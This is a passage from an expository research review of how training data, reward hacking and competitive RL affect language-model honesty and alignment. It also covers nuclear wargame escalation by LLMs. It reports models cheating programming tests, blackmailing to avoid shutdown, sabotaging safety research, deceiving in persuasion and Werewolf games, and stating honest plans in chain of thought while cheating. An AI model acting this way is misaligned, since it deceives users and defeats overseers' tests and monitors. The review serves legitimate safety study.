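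OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) added that stage. Researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents between pretraining and RL, a step called *midtraining*. The RL covered mathematics, coding and similar reasoning. Afterwards, the models trained on good and bad examples still differed in the expected direction on the original questions, but by less. On more realistic conversations, both usually did as well as or better than a model without the extra documents, and neither was consistently ahead of the other. When acting as agents, all three did about equally well on average.

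These results count against the idea that a few hundred thousand stories can fix a model's character. They also fit poorly with the idea that RL makes a model ruthless, because behaviour in most of the conversation tests improved during RL, even though the RL included no safety training. OpenAI suggests that documents about AI misbehaviour of either kind may mainly make the subject more prominent to the model.

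### When words and actions come apart

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a motive learned from documents would persist after training on other data. Models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. They could follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had the least work, or pick the cheapest crew. The team trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. The model then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both rules gave the same answer.

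When the two rules disagreed, this model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The team then repeated the last stage with 164 of the examples (2 per cent) changed to favour the cheapest crew, and the share fell to 13 per cent. The two versions were hard to tell apart in conversation. Both could describe the charter, and their answers expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit about equally often.

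This is a problem for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument, because a goal that a model can state may not be the one that guides its actions. In another version of the experiment, Baines and colleagues used RL on the ambiguous cases. Some models quoted the charter in their chain of thought and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The team couldn't tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

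The formula also doesn't explain the RL result, since both rules led to the same rewarded answer and it gives no reason for one to displace the other. Without a chain of thought, the model trained on the charter ended up following it only 8 percentage points more often than a comparison model, down from 34 points when it had learned from examples. This may be because finding the lowest price is easier than applying several rules in order, so a model that tries to follow the charter would make more mistakes and get less reward. If so, a game could weaken a good motive without rewarding a bad one, just because the bad one is easier to act on.

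Most of these experiments used a single training run for each condition, and choosing a cheap crew is only mildly bad behaviour. Anthropic has reported better results with other kinds of document. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training on very similar scenarios reduced the blackmail but did not improve behaviour on a broader assessment. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories of admirable AIs did help, even though they looked nothing like the tests. In related work, Anthropic compared ordinary fine-tuning with and without documents that explain a model's intended values. The documents helped at every size tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 fine-tuning examples.

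Anthropic and OpenAI used different documents, models and tests, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The results may depend on whether the documents give reasons for good behaviour and whether later training is consistent with them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes adding reflections written as the desired character to ordinary documents from the beginning of pretraining.

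### Is prediction safe in itself?

Training on human text doesn't make a model good, because a text predictor can imitate a con artist as readily as a nurse. The model learns good characters that post-training can select, but it also learns plenty of bad ones.

Prediction may also require more than imitation. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that a scientist who reports the result of an experiment only has to copy it down, but a network that predicts the report has to work the result out. Training for prediction therefore doesn't stop at human ability, and the network that simulates human characters need not work like a human mind. Byrnes rejects this argument.

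Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about whether the network itself has goals. At one end, which they take seriously, the network has aims of its own and merely plays the assistant. At the other, it is a neutral simulator and only its characters have goals. One of their experiments is hard to fit neatly with either view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which the user was about to toss a coin, and would ask for a probability calculation if it came up heads or a plan to poison a city's water if it came up tails. Asked only to continue the user's text, the model predicted heads 88 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent. Before post-training, the model gave roughly even odds in tests of this kind. Post-training had shifted its predictions towards outcomes that lead to tasks the assistant prefers, even when it was not writing the assistant's lines. This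 preference is harmless, but the result suggests that post-training can do more than select which character the model plays.

Marks and colleagues think personas could continue to explain models' behaviour as well as they do now, but they are unsure. They think much more post-training would give networks more chances to develop goals that don't belong to any character. Training on data that people have no senses for, such as readings from industrial sensors, might also make models less like human characters. They point out that assistants learn to hold conversations, not to produce "strange text outputs that decode into motions of robotic arms". Robot models such as RT-2 do learn to produce such outputs, so the argument that training mostly reuses human characters is weaker for these models.

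### What pictures can teach

Video also shows human conduct. People on film wait their turn, comfort crying children and return lost wallets, and a network that predicts the footage has to learn some of these regularities. But footage often leaves out what else people could have done. A clip of someone returning a wallet doesn't show that the person thought about keeping it, or that friends would have disapproved if they had. Novels, court judgments and advice columns describe such things. People in many videos talk about them too, but a model trained only on the pixels doesn't receive the audio.

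Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* that images can affect a model's character. They generated 700 ominous pictures on themes from AI safety research, with details such as dark laboratories and surveillance cameras. They then trained vision-language models to answer 4,200 neutral questions about the pictures, such as what a scene showed. The questions and answers were meant to avoid any mention of danger or safety. Afterwards, the models were much harder to trick into helping with harmful requests. Across three sets of attacks, the average success rate fell from 38.8 to 14.2 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 68.7 to 23.8 per cent for an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The trained models refused only about 2 to 3 per cent of harmless requests.

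The team thinks threatening pictures bring out a cautious persona. In one model, they found an internal feature associated with words such as "warning" and "refuse". Strengthening it in the original model made attacks succeed less often, and suppressing it in the trained model made them succeed more often.

It is less clear that the pictures caused the change. Yang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on harmless pictures, such as gardens, with the same kinds of question. They trained only the language part of the network, using text answers, and left the part that processes images unchanged. GPT-4o-mini was given the description used to generate each picture when it wrote those answers, so some of the gloomy atmosphere may have reached the model through words. The results also depended heavily on which AI wrote the descriptions and answers. With 60 pictures each, one set of attacks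 succeeded 12 per cent of the time when GPT-4o-mini wrote them and 28.8 per cent when Gemini-3-pro did. Yang and colleagues attribute this mostly to clearer pictures, but also suggest that GPT-4o-mini's concise answers taught the model to give short refusals.

Even if the pictures were responsible, the models had already learned from text what a threat was and what a cautious assistant would do. The experiment suggests that images can bring out a character a model has already learned. It can't show that a network could learn that character from images alone. Refusing harmful requests is also only a small part of having good values.

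### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares models that have the same size and training signal and differ only in whether they learned from text or video. Tice and colleagues varied what the text contained, and Yang and colleagues started from models that had already learned from text. Comparing a chatbot with a Go program doesn't help much either, because the chatbot began by predicting human writing, while the Go program learned entirely from reward.

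A fair test would pretrain two networks with the same number of parameters and the same computing power. One would learn to predict silent footage of people, and the other would learn to predict plain written descriptions of the same footage. A third could be trained on ordinary human writing, which includes gossip, advice and moral judgement. Comparing the first two networks would show the effect of the medium, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of what people choose to write about.

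The video network wouldn't understand a questionnaire, so the researchers could instead train all three networks with the same rewards in the same simple game, shown as pictures to one and as text to the others. They could then check whether each network took another player's tools when that raised its score. They would need to repeat the test with several penalty strengths (β). If the network trained on human writing behaved better only when β was high, its values would be real but easy to override. Each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, so a large developer could afford a small version of this experiment.

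## Do competitive simulations teach models to deceive?

A network may learn to take another player's tools if that raises its score, or to lie if the players can talk. Researchers have trained language models to win over simulated customers, hide their identity in party games and pass programming tests, then checked how honestly the models behaved. Deception rose in many of these experiments, though often by small amounts. Training on programming tasks, which had no opponent, produced the broadest misconduct.

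### A boat and a diplomat

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an RL agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish first, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

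Developers often add rewards along the way because an agent learns slowly if it only gets a reward at the finish. DeepMind (2020) used the boat to show that these extra rewards can change which strategy is best. They don't if each one has the form

bonus = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ measures how good a state is, s is the old state and s′ is the new one. (This version ignores the discounting of later rewards.) Suppose Φ is the number of metres along the course. A boat that goes from the 100-metre mark to the 130-metre mark and back gains 30 points and then loses them, so going in circles earns nothing. CoastRunners gave points for every target and never took them back.

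Unlike the boat that hacked its reward, Diplomacy players have someone to deceive. They negotiate in private and can break any promise. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered Meta's agent Cicero in 40 anonymous online games in 2022. Cicero's average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents. The researchers say Cicero was "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to, but critics have replied that it made deals and then broke them.

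Both descriptions can be accurate because an agent built like Cicero can make a promise it plans to keep, then change its plan and break the promise a few minutes later. One part of Cicero planned moves, and a language model turned the plan into messages. That language model had learned from almost 13 million messages in human games, each labelled with the moves it implied. The labels came from another model, which the team had trained only on exchanges where an automatic lie detector found no lie about a player's orders. Cicero's messages therefore usually matched its plan at that moment. But it planned again every time it sent or received a message, with only a weak penalty for contradicting what it had already said. A filter also blocked messages that would make its plan less likely to succeed, such as one that warned a neighbour of an attack.

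Cicero provides little evidence about whether rewards teach models to lie. Its designers used RL to learn which moves were valuable, but they left out dialogue because simulating it would have taken too much computation. Cicero learned to write messages by imitation, and what honesty it had came mainly from how it was designed. More recent experiments do reward models for what they say.

### Customers, voters and followers

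In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to persuade people. Each model received a real product description, a political candidate's biography or a news article, and wrote two sales pitches, campaign messages or social media posts about it. GPT-4o-mini played twenty audience members with different biographies, who each chose the message they preferred. The model then learned to imitate the winning message and the reasoning it had written before that message. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

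El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. They tested the models on new products, candidates and articles, and had GPT-4o compare each message with its source. The table gives the results for the second version. "Deceptive" means that a sales pitch misrepresented the product, or that a campaign message or post contained disinformation.

| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
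|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention what the case was made of. After training, the pitch praised its soft silicone, although the product description doesn't mention silicone. In another, an article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post put the number at 80. Populist rhetoric in the campaign messages also rose after training, from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama.

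The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports these changes as relative increases, which makes them look larger. Its "188.6% more disinformation" refers to a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's posts. It also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The test used 1,024 products, so Qwen's increase in deceptive pitches amounts to about four messages.

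The gain in persuasion is better established. When people compared sales pitches from the original and trained versions of Llama, they chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent). The result with simulated customers was very close to this.

It is less clear that the models won because they lied. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education instead of by biographies. The models became about as persuasive as before, or more so. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections still rose, but on average election disinformation didn't rise, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

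The size of the rise also suggests that Qwen did more than copy the winning posts. If 1.7 per cent of its original posts contained disinformation, then at most 3.4 per cent of pairs contained such a post, so at most 3.4 per cent of winning posts did, even if the audience preferred the false post every time. A model that only copied the winners would stay within that limit, but Qwen exceeded it with both kinds of training. The training may have taught a more vivid and specific style, which gives a model more opportunities to get facts wrong. El and Zou could train another copy on messages chosen at random to see how much of the rise comes from the extra training alone.

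The set-up also made it unusually low-risk to invent product claims. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, so they could not learn that the case wasn't silicone. Real customers can read the label, return the product and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that training on feedback from real people might produce less deception for this reason.

### Werewolves among the villagers

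In some games, lying is part of the rules. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and know who the others are. The villagers outnumber them but don't know whom to trust. Each night the werewolves kill someone, and each day the surviving players talk and vote to remove a suspect, so a werewolf who always told the truth would soon lose.

A reward for winning doesn't reliably teach models to play hidden-role games well. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on each of six such games, with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, where players vote on who goes on missions, it rose only from about 0.23 to 0.39. It is hard to tell from a single reward at the end of a long conversation which remarks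 helped, and the result also depends on what the other players did.

The method did work when the model always played Avalon's Assassin, who can win at the end of the game by identifying one particular opponent. The reward then depended mostly on a single judgement. The model also learned to say very little during the game and focus on that choice.

Rewards for particular skills worked better. When one model was rewarded for correctly identifying each Avalon player's team, its accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to influence votes. Each model played the werewolves' ally in a short version of Werewolf, chose a player who was not a werewolf, and earned a reward when others voted against that player. Success rose for all five models tested, by between 2.1 and 28.7 per cent. Developers who find that rewarding only wins teaches too little might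 turn to rewards like this one, which directly rewards a model for misleading a group.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, had more success with a reward for winning. They trained Qwen3 models on three hidden-role games, including Werewolf, and kept three others for testing. The models first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won, then trained with GRPO, playing each starting position eight times. The model being trained controlled one player, frozen copies of an earlier version played its teammates, and Google's Gemma-3-27B played the other side.

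The 4-billion-parameter model won 33 per cent of the training games at the start, 57 per cent after imitation and 81 per cent after 180 rounds of RL. On games it had never practised, its win rates at the same stages were 39, 40 and 54 per cent. The reward may have worked here and not for Zhang and colleagues because the model started with imitation, which also helped RL work for OpenAI's *Minecraft* agent. This is only a guess, because the two teams also used different models and opponents.

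He and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label what the players said. When the trained model was on the hidden side, it accused someone it knew to be innocent in 34 per cent of its speeches, compared with 22 per cent after imitation and 17 per cent before any training. After 240 rounds of RL the figure reached 40 per cent. Over the same period, factual claims the player knew to be false fell from 20 per cent of speeches to 7. The reward favoured deception that is harder to expose, since other players can check a false claim about an earlier vote against the record of the game but can't check whether someone really finds Robert suspicious.

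The same reward made the model more open when it played for the majority, which usually wins by sharing information. In Werewolf, the Seer is a villager who can learn one player's identity each night. After training with this reward, the Seer announced what it had found in 63 per cent of speeches, up from 35 per cent after imitation training. The villagers also voted together more often.

The model had apparently learned how to fool Gemma more than how to fool players in general. When it played the hidden side, RL raised its win rate against Gemma from 52 to 74 per cent, but its win rate against a newer Qwen model that it hadn't played in training stayed at 37.5 per cent. On the majority side, the gains were about as large against either opponent.

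To see whether these habits spread beyond the games, He and colleagues used 290 conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product's zip.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Conceals or equivocates | States a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 rounds of RL | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
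| After 240 rounds of RL | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

RL had no clear effect on how truthful the model was, since the small changes in the first column after imitation could be chance. It did change how the model misled people, in the same direction as in the games. A monitor that checked only for false statements would report a large improvement, because the model made half as many as the original model did, but most customers still wouldn't learn about the zip.

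This evidence is limited because the framing figures come from one training run of one small model against one opponent, with no human players. The model was also dishonest in most of these conversations before it had played any games. Still, the result shows that a habit from a game can appear in ordinary assistant work, and that a single measure of lying could miss it.

### From cheating on a test to blackmail

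Programming tasks have a simpler reward. The model writes code, a program runs tests on it, and code that passes earns points. But code can pass without solving the problem. It can detect the test's inputs and return the expected answers, or stop the program before the tests begin, so that no test reports a failure.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what happens when models learn tricks like these. The researchers gave a model information about possible hacks and trained it with RL in programming environments from the company's production training, chosen because the hacks would work in them. The model learned to cheat. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage AI safety research, none of which the training had rewarded. This is emergent misalignment, as in the insecure-code experiment, but here it came from RL on the kind of tasks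 that developers use to train models.

The likely explanation is the one Marks and colleagues give for insecure code: rewarding the cheating also makes a generally dishonest character more likely.

Outsiders have had mixed success in reproducing the result. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports work at the UK AI Security Institute on four open models from two families, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them, all four models still learned to use them at most of the settings tested. Broader misconduct appeared much less consistently. One test puts the model in a trading firm that will expand its AI programme if another human manager breaks the rules, and checks whether the model fabricates a violation. The smaller Olmo model, after reading invented documents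 about the hacks and then learning to cheat, fabricated one in 65 per cent of attempts in one run and 39 per cent in another. But its rate on each of the other tests was 10 per cent or lower, and a comparison model that had no chance to cheat also drifted slightly towards misconduct.

Golechha and colleagues also noticed that when they used a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, the model more often described an honest attempt at the problem in its chain of thought and then cheated anyway. This matters for oversight because such a penalty may keep a model's words close to human text without keeping its actions honest.

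*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) is the clearest open replication. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that a correct solution would fail, and told the model about possible hacks. In some runs the model learned to cheat almost every time, and misconduct rose at about the point where cheating began. Misconduct didn't rise in the runs where the model never learned to cheat. The tests for misconduct included the trading firm and a scenario in which the model could use blackmail to stop its company installing a system that detects misaligned AI.

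### What stops the spread

The simplest remedy is to train the model in an environment it can't cheat. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes in their programming tasks, the model didn't learn to hack and misconduct stayed low. Anthropic also found that preventing the hacking worked. But developers have to find the loopholes first, which can be difficult. OpenAI put CoastRunners into its benchmark after wrongly assuming that a high score meant a good race. The remedy is also hard to apply to Werewolf, where framing a villager is a legitimate way to win.

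Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, is to leave the loophole open and tell the model that using it is acceptable. During training, developers add an instruction such as "the only goal here is to pass the tests, and hacking them is fine", and remove it afterwards. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating with permission is no longer a sign of bad character, just as writing insecure code wasn't when users had asked for it. Similarly, a teacher who asks pupils to find ways to cheat in a mock exam probably won't make them less honest elsewhere.

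In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained this way cheated as much as the others but scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in Anthropic's study, and that Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. The UK team found no measurable benefit. In the online discussion of Golechha and colleagues' results, someone replying from the team's side accepted that low rates of misconduct and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much from that part of the experiment.

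Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model the same message before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke well of hacking, defended that view in debates and approved of its own cheating. Putting the message in a prompt keeps the harm from learning to cheat small, but the documents did not. The four runs that started from this model scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the connection between hacking and misconduct that they were supposed to break.

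A second set of documents, which linked reward hacking to a particular style of moral reasoning, did work as intended. Once the model learned to reward hack, it reasoned in that style more often. Giving a model a new association seems easier than removing an old one, at least with a few hundred million tokens of text. As in the experiment with the trading voyages, the model's statements about its values poorly predicted how later training would change it.

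Ordinary safety training also helps, but it can hide the misconduct that remains. Dubiński and colleagues report that in Anthropic's study, training the model to behave well in conversations eliminated misconduct on tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

Their experiments show how specific the remaining triggers can be. In one, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When it was asked about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 90 per cent of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless conversations. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned under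 standard testing, but 25 per cent were misaligned when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code.

Inoculation prompts can become triggers too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for them. When they used the same prompt with unrelated questions after training, 21.6 per cent of answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written its own. RL is closer to the second case, because the model learns from its own attempts. Including written reasoning in the training data also cut the rate, from 6.3 to 3.1 per cent in a different model. Dubiński and colleagues didn't use RL, so these experiments don't show how often inoculation leaves triggers in a model like Claude.

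A model that learned to bluff in the game Werewolf might behave well in normal conversations but deceive people when a task resembles the game, for instance when several agents discuss which of them made a mistake. Tests should therefore include situations with hidden information, votes and rival teams, as well as ordinary questions.

### Is it the competition?

The programming tasks led to blackmail and false accusations even though they had no opponent and nobody to persuade, so competition isn't necessary for the effect. In these cases, as in CoastRunners, the score rewarded something the designers didn't want. Competition probably makes this more common, because a false claim can be the quickest way to beat a rival for votes or customers. But competition can also reward honesty, as it did for the villagers.

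It may matter more whether the deception breaks a rule. Werewolf allows lying, so a model that reads the rules has in effect been given an inoculation prompt. That could explain why He and colleagues found a change in the style of deception outside the games but no clear loss of truthfulness. El and Zou, however, told their models to be truthful and then rewarded whatever the audience liked. Golechha and colleagues rewarded hacks they had asked the model not to use. If the explanation based on character is right, these two set-ups should do more damage than Werewolf, but nobody has compared them directly. A researcher could train two copies of a model on the same bluffing game, tell one that all the players have agreed to bluff and the other that bluffing is forbidden, and reward both for winning.

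These experiments provide very little evidence about video or other non-text data, because the models read and wrote only text, even when it described a village or a shop. CoastRunners is the exception, where the agent exploited its score in much the same way as the programming models did. Pictures might still have some effect, for example by making a game easier to distinguish from real work, but there is no sign that a model needs them to learn to deceive.

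El and Zou could easily extend the sales experiment to separate the effect of competition from that of poor checking. They could keep the two competing pitches and also show the simulated customers the original product description. If the models still won more customers but stopped making up claims about silicone, the problem would be the customers' earlier inability to check the pitches rather than the competition itself.

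## Does wargaming make models more likely to escalate?

Researchers can test a finished model in a wargame, which leaves its weights unchanged, or train a model to win one. People often conflate the two in public debate. Nearly all the evidence about models choosing nuclear war comes from testing, so it shows how models behave in crisis games but not whether training on wargames would make them more aggressive.

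### Testing models in a nuclear crisis

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes and partly repeats an influential early test from 2024 by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In each game of the 2024 test, a single model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, and each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated early, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base escalated the most, and it was the only model without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training stage in which developers reward answers that people prefer. These models are now several generations old.

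The best-known test, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), is more recent. It had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move and then chose their own at the same time. They chose from a 30-step escalation ladder, adapted from nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's 1965 ladder. The models read a description of each step but didn't see the numbers.

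| Value | Option | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete Surrender | Unconditional withdrawal, with reparations |
| −5 | Minimal Concession | Symbolic gestures of restraint |
| 0 | Return to Start Line | All forces go back to where they began |
| 100 | Maximum Conventional Effort | All-out war without nuclear weapons |
| 125 | Nuclear Signaling | A warning that nuclear use is possible |
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
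| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | Aiming at major cities and demanding surrender |
| 1000 | Strategic Nuclear War | An attack on the capital and population centres |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. That figure counts every move at 450 or above, including some that are only threats, such as the one at 850, so it may slightly overstate how often weapons were used. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulates accidents, which gave nuclear-level moves a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more extreme. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those cases and several tactical strikes in the other.

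No model chose any of the eight options below zero, even when losing. The most conciliatory move any model chose was to return to the start line, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

Payne also compared the intention a model declared each turn (its signal) with the action it chose, which didn't have to match. Claude's signals matched its actions 84 per cent of the time at low levels of the ladder. When its action fell between 200 and 500, the action went beyond the signal 70 per cent of the time. Payne sees this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. But according to the paper's description of a turn, the rival saw the signal only on the next turn, alongside the action, so a false signal could shape Claude's reputation but couldn't mislead the rival about that action.

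Payne had no human players to compare the models with, but cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

### Deadlines and last rounds

Some of Payne's games could run for up to 40 turns, while others ended after 12 to 20, when whoever held more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its long games against other models and won six of its eight short ones. The median of the highest step it reached was 175 in the long games and 900 in the short ones. In one short game it held back for 18 turns, then chose the tactical strikes that an accident turned into all-out war.

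Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained may become aggressive when time is running out. This is plausible, but the games with deadlines also had different stories from the long games. In one, the players read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and that "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." In another, they read that all options had to be considered, in a passage that mentioned the nuclear taboo. The long games were about alliances and rising powers. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

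*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested the effect of a known end point more cleanly, using a much simpler game. In each round, two agents choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The prompt lists the outcomes from best to worst: attacking while the other side does nothing, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Each of four models played 20 games under each of four conditions, for a total of 320 games.

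| Condition | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents, told there are exactly ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents who can send public messages | 42.5% |

Every game had a maximum of ten rounds, so the third condition changed only what the agents knew. Many of them reasoned backwards from the last round, where there is no future peace to protect and attacking is better whatever the other side does. If both sides expect war in round ten, they have no peace to protect in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. War broke out in the first round in 60 of the 80 games in this condition.

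Some of the increase with three agents comes from having one more player who might attack. If the agents in each model's games had attacked independently and as often as before, a third player would have raised the overall rate from 65 to about 71 per cent. The rest seems to come from a change in behaviour. Anthropic's Sonnet, for example, never went to war in the two-player game with an unknown end, but did so in 30 per cent of three-player games.

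The prompt also left something important open, which was whether peaceful rounds add up. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and there is a probability q that the other side will stay peaceful throughout and otherwise it attacks at once. Over n rounds, the expected scores are

attack now: 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

stay peaceful: 2nq

If every round counts, staying peaceful in a ten-round game is better whenever q is above 1 in 18. But if only the final outcome counts, staying peaceful is worth 2q however long the game lasts, and attacking is always better. Sonnet wrote about protecting a series of good outcomes, while GPT-5 wrote about avoiding the worst outcome. Some of the apparent difference in their aggression may come from two reasonable readings of the same instructions.

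### Where the escalation comes from

Payne thinks much of it comes from the models themselves, including their safety training. On this hypothesis, RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that holds until the model faces certain defeat. Even then, it tried to limit the damage, for example by avoiding population centres. The result for GPT-4-Base fits this hypothesis, since it was the only model without RLHF and the most aggressive. Panda and Reddie (2026) reverse the hypothesis in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, describing it as a claim that RLHF causes escalation.

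Models behave differently under identical rules. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached 850 on the escalation ladder in a 16-turn game. In Chupilkin's basic game, GPT-5 went to war in 19 of 20 games and Sonnet in none.

The models' ranking changes from one game to the other. Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the 450 threshold in 86 per cent of its games in Payne's tournament, more often than either rival, but Sonnet was by far the most peaceful model in Chupilkin's game. OpenAI's model was the most restrained in Payne's long games, but GPT-5 was the most warlike in Chupilkin's. The two studies may not have used the same versions, but the results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that each company's training produces a generally hawkish or dovish model. How hawkish a model is seems to depend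 heavily on how it interprets the situation.

Panda and Reddie look for an explanation in the training data instead. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written on how to end a nuclear war or live with defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and express their doubts in private meetings that are not in any model's training data. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn a distorted picture of how leaders think.

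Some evidence suggests that models in wargames repeat what was in their training data. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found that France always invaded Russia in 1812 in their Napoleonic games, whatever the state of the simulated world. But Panda and Reddie offer their account only as a plausible explanation, and it doesn't explain why models presumably trained on much the same strategists behave so differently. Researchers could test the account directly by changing the training corpus, as Tice and colleagues did with stories about AI. They could pretrain one model with extra accounts of crises that ended peacefully and another without them, then put both through the same game.

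League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the rules of the game lead models to escalate. They had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. When the players set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. The players also avoided war after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the game escalated to nuclear use.

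They ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their players also described their moves freely, while Payne's chose from a menu, and this difference may matter as much as the objective. But the details of Payne's game give their suspicion some support. On each turn, the side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game outright, so every concession helped the other side. When the program calculated territory, it counted a threat against cities as only 350 until someone had used a nuclear weapon, and in full after that, which made first use more valuable. The prompts also encouraged escalation. In the alliance scenario, they included a warning that backing down would set off a cascade of defections.

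Under such rules, we would expect a player who wants to win never to concede, so this behavior doesn't show that the model would advise a real government against making concessions. Chupilkin's prompt likewise describes a one-sided attack as the best outcome. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a NATO Arctic wargame, also concludes that a credible AI adversary needs clear and detailed objectives. It found that AI players could be too rational and understate the role of a leader's psychology and domestic politics.

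The three explanations are compatible. A model might learn the logic of threats from its pretraining text, learn some restraint from RLHF, and then play a game in which restrained players lose. League and Dawson propose a small experiment that would partly show how much each one matters. They would run a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying whether the players choose moves from a menu or write their own, and whether they are given goals or set them.

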